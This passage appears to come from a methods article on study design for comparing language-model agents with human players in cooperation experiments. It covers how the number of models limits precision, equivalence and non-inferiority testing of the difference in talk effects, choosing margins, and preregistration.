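With five models and 200 runs per model in each condition, the standard error is √(0.09/5 + 0.5/1,000) = √0.0185, or about 0.14. With so few models, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, or about 38 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 runs in each condition as 1,000 subjects would give a margin of about 4 points. The table keeps the total at 1,000 runs per condition and spreads them over more models.

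| Models | Runs of each model per condition | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 38 points |
| 10 | 100 | 22 points |
| 20 | 50 | 15 points |

More runs of the same five models would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 38 points to 37.

Lin advises treating results as essentially descriptive when a study has fewer than five models, and suggests about 20 for statistical methods that estimate how much models vary. Even 20 models may provide less information than these methods assume if many come from the same developer and respond alike. Prompt wording is another source of variation to estimate, because six versions of the instructions are a small sample of the possible ones.

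Lorè and colleagues calculated their narrow intervals by repeatedly resampling whole pairs of agents, since two agents who play ten rounds together influence each other. These intervals correctly describe how precisely the study measured its four models, but they don't indicate what a fifth model would do.

### Showing that two effects are the same size

Suppose talk raises cooperation by 40 points among people and by 10 among agents. With five models, 200 runs each and 200 pairs of people per condition, counting one choice per pair, the 95% interval for D, the agents' effect minus the human effect, runs from about −67 to +7 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, even though the agents' effect is only a quarter of the human one. A small enough study will almost always find no significant difference between people and agents.

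In equivalence testing, the researchers presume that the two effects differ by at least a margin chosen in advance, say 15 points. They conclude that the effects are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for D lies between −15 and +15. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of whether D is above −15 and one of whether it is below +15.

For example, in an unrelated field, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points set beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter. The difference was 0.115, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval just excludes zero, so there may well be a real difference, but the whole interval is below the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by that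 standard.

The margin can be based on how much people differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, multiplies that difference by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. Here, the equivalent would be the difference between the effects of communication in two groups of people, perhaps at two universities. This keeps the standard realistic, but if the human groups differ a lot, almost any agent would pass. The margin should also be well below the human effect. If talk raises people's cooperation by 20 points, an agent whose cooperation rises by only 6 could pass with a 15-point margin.

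With five models, the 90% interval for D would extend about 29 points either way, too wide to establish equivalence even if the estimate were exactly zero. With 20 models and 50 runs each, it would extend just under 15 points, so the study could establish equivalence only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. A convincing test of whether AI agents in general match people needs many more models and more human participants.

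*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies an equivalence test to the quantity that matters here, a model's effect minus the human effect. Its standard error includes the variation among responses but not the differences between models, so the test suits a claim about one named model with one prompt. That claim is much easier to establish than one about AI agents in general. With 1,000 runs and 500 pairs of people per condition, the 90% interval for a single model would extend only about 6 points either way.

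To test only whether talk helps agents at least nearly as much as it helps people, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which checks one side of the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compared this test with an equivalence test in simulations of models that label data. Models that were better than people passed the non-inferiority test 98% of the time and the equivalence test 3% of the time. They should rarely pass the equivalence test, because being better is also a difference. The equivalence test also needed substantially more data.

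The researchers should register the margin, the main comparison and the prompts before collecting any data. Lin notes that language models make it easy to try many versions and report the one that worked. Here, with six wordings, two action orders and several payoff tables, the researchers could calculate dozens of versions of D for every model, and some would probably fall within 15 points of zero by chance.
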